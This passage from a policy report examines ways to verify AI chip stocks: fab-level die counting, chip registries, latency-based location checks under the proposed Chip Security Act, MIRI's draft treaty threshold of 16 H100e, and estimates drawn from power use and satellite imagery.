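Monitoring at the fab detects chips earliest, and it is the only one of these methods that would record a die bank before its owner packaged the dies. Counting at the fab also resembles the problem of accounting for nuclear material in bulk, because many dies fail and the number of failures is uncertain in advance.

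Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and reports a yield of 50 percent, which gives 30,000 good dies. If the real yield was 55 percent, there are another 3,000 good dies, enough to start 1,500 packages with two dies each. Checking the wafer count would not reveal the extra dies, because the count is the same in both cases. To detect them, inspectors would have to see the test results or count the scrap, and then test some of the rejected dies.

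Yields are among a foundry's most closely guarded secrets, since a rival could use them to work out the foundry's costs. Test results can also reveal which customers have new products coming. An inspectorate could limit the harm from disclosure by publishing only totals, or by installing counters that record how many wafers and packages pass but not their designs. But a counter can't distinguish an AI die from another large die, so someone would still have to check the designs.

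This approach is more practical than it sounds because the burden falls on the few foundries, memory makers and packaging firms that dominate production. But the monitoring must cover all of them. If one country refuses access, its output can still only be estimated from components.

#### Chip registries

A registry gives each chip an identity and records who owns it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking the chip supply chain so that nobody could avoid detection by collecting a large number of unrecorded chips. His larger aim was to verify compliance with rules about training AI models. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the owner had reported its training runs honestly. Inspectors could learn little about a country's training from such a sample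 if many of the country's chips were missing from the registry.

Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million chips in 2026 would add about 16,000 entries a day to a registry, which is a manageable amount of data. Transfers are harder to track because a chip may pass through a contractor, a server maker, a reseller and a cloud company before anyone uses it, and each has to report the change. A registry of packages also needs to list which server or rack each package is in, or officials will have to open machines to find the numbers. Like the treaty rule that counts a missile by its first stage, a registry works best if the designated part is hard to replace and has an identity that nobody can remove. Chips can store a secret key and use it to sign messages, and this key is much harder to move to a replica than a sticker is.

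Companies may object because anyone who gained access to the registry could see what competing companies had bought. A leak would also give foreign intelligence agencies a map of a country's computing capacity. Letting each government hold its own registry would reduce this risk but make it harder for others to trust the figures.

Old chips are the biggest gap. By the end of 2025, companies had already sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. A registry that started with new production would omit those chips until their owners declared them, and an owner could hide some by not declaring them. The gap would become less important as new chips were added and old ones failed, but it could still matter for years.

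#### Location verification

A chip can help show where it is by answering a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time between message and answer limits the distance:

maximum distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending it a message, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The round trip over fibre to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Slow equipment can only make a chip seem further away than it is. The reply must be signed with the chip's own key, or a different chip could send it.

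The method can check every connected chip each day without a visit, whereas a random sample covers only part of the stock on one date. A response also shows that the serial number belongs to a working chip, which the labels in the Super Micro case could not show. It doesn't prove that the chip can run at its full rated speed, though. A chip that is switched off or in storage doesn't respond, so confirming where it is would still require an inspection.

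The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The check could use signals from the chip, inspections of facilities or statements by companies, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. These options differ greatly in strength. If the Commerce Department accepted a buyer's statement alone, the check would rely on the same kind of document that prosecutors say the defendants falsified.

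The version the committee passed lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the permitted mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or owners can prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training and read only the March text, but the point about notice is sound. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the mechanism would have to work only "to the maximum extent practicable".

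Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the bill's tracking requirements are feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia later said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own chip-tracking technology. This gives Foster's account some support.

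The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That is small next to the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro allegations, but it leaves out what chipmakers and their customers would spend.

How much location checks reduce privacy depends on their design. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that signal-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is plausible if the system reports only that a chip is inside an approved country. A system with many servers and exact timings would reveal much more, and foreign customers would have to trust whoever holds the records.

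By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package. Even if it became law, the act would not cover chips that never leave the United States or chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. It could therefore help enforce export controls but would not produce a worldwide total of chips.

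#### Cluster thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to prevent its premature creation. The treaty would require chips in any cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) to be declared and moved to monitored facilities.

The limit of 16 H100e is a small amount of hardware. An owner could keep at most two eight-GPU H100 servers, which reach the limit exactly, or six GB200 processors, at 2.5 H100e each. One NVL72 rack is about 11 times the limit, but an owner could keep 106 H20s.

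The choice of number format affects who has to report. Thirty Huawei 910Cs count as about 24 H100e or 12, depending on how the method treats their lack of an 8-bit format, so the treaty would cover them under one method and exempt them under the other. A treaty therefore needs an official list that gives each chip a fixed value, and a procedure for adding new chips.

Any threshold also gives owners a reason to split their hardware. An owner could divide 10,000 H100s into 625 groups of 16, each of them exempt. To try to prevent this, MIRI's draft calls for monitoring new chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared cluster. That wouldn't cover chips that owners already have, so governments would have to find those through sales records, declarations and inspections.

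At about $30,000 per H100, 16 of them cost $480,000, which a university department or a medium-sized company might spend. Raising the limit from 16 to 1,000 H100e would exempt such users, but hidden clusters could then be more than 60 times as large. MIRI chose a low limit because it fears that small clusters could become dangerous as AI methods improve. Someone who thinks that is unlikely will find the intrusion hard to justify, and governments that run military clusters may refuse inspections under either limit.

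### Electricity and satellite images

Outsiders can check some declarations without the owner's help, because large clusters need a great deal of electricity. A site's power supply gives a rough maximum for the number of chips running there:

chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the server or rack. Overhead covers cooling and losses, and 1.25 is a reasonable assumption for a modern site. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, and an NVL72 rack roughly 120.

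| Hardware in a 100-megawatt site | Power per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 1.28 kilowatts | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 1.67 kilowatts | 48,000 | 120,000 |

The same electricity supply could therefore support almost twice as much computing capacity, depending on the chip model. Inspectors who know only the power use can't tell the two sites apart. If they also know the model from shipping records, they can check the owner's declaration against the power use. An owner who declares 48,000 GB200 processors in use, but whose site never draws more than 40 megawatts, either uses them lightly or doesn't have them all. A site that draws far more than its declared chips could use deserves a visit, although the extra load may come from ordinary servers.

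Satellite images show buildings, substations, generators and cooling equipment, and repeated images show when each appeared. They help find large undeclared sites and estimate their size before an inspection, but they can't show what is inside the buildings. Epoch AI's first estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips relied partly on such images and was too high by more than a million, mostly because of an assumption about chips at other sites.

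This approach also finds only part of the stock. The large sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 probably held about half of all the capacity sold by then. A cluster at MIRI's threshold would use about 25 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars, and satellites would not detect it.

Power data would not have exposed the warehouses in the Super Micro case either, because servers in storage use no electricity. But prosecutors also allege that the defendants helped produce false leases to suggest Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). An auditor could have checked with the landlord and the electricity company whether Company-1 had that space. At 1.28 kilowatts per GPU and the same overhead, 74,000 H100s would need about 118 megawatts, and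 a utility would certainly know about a supply that large.
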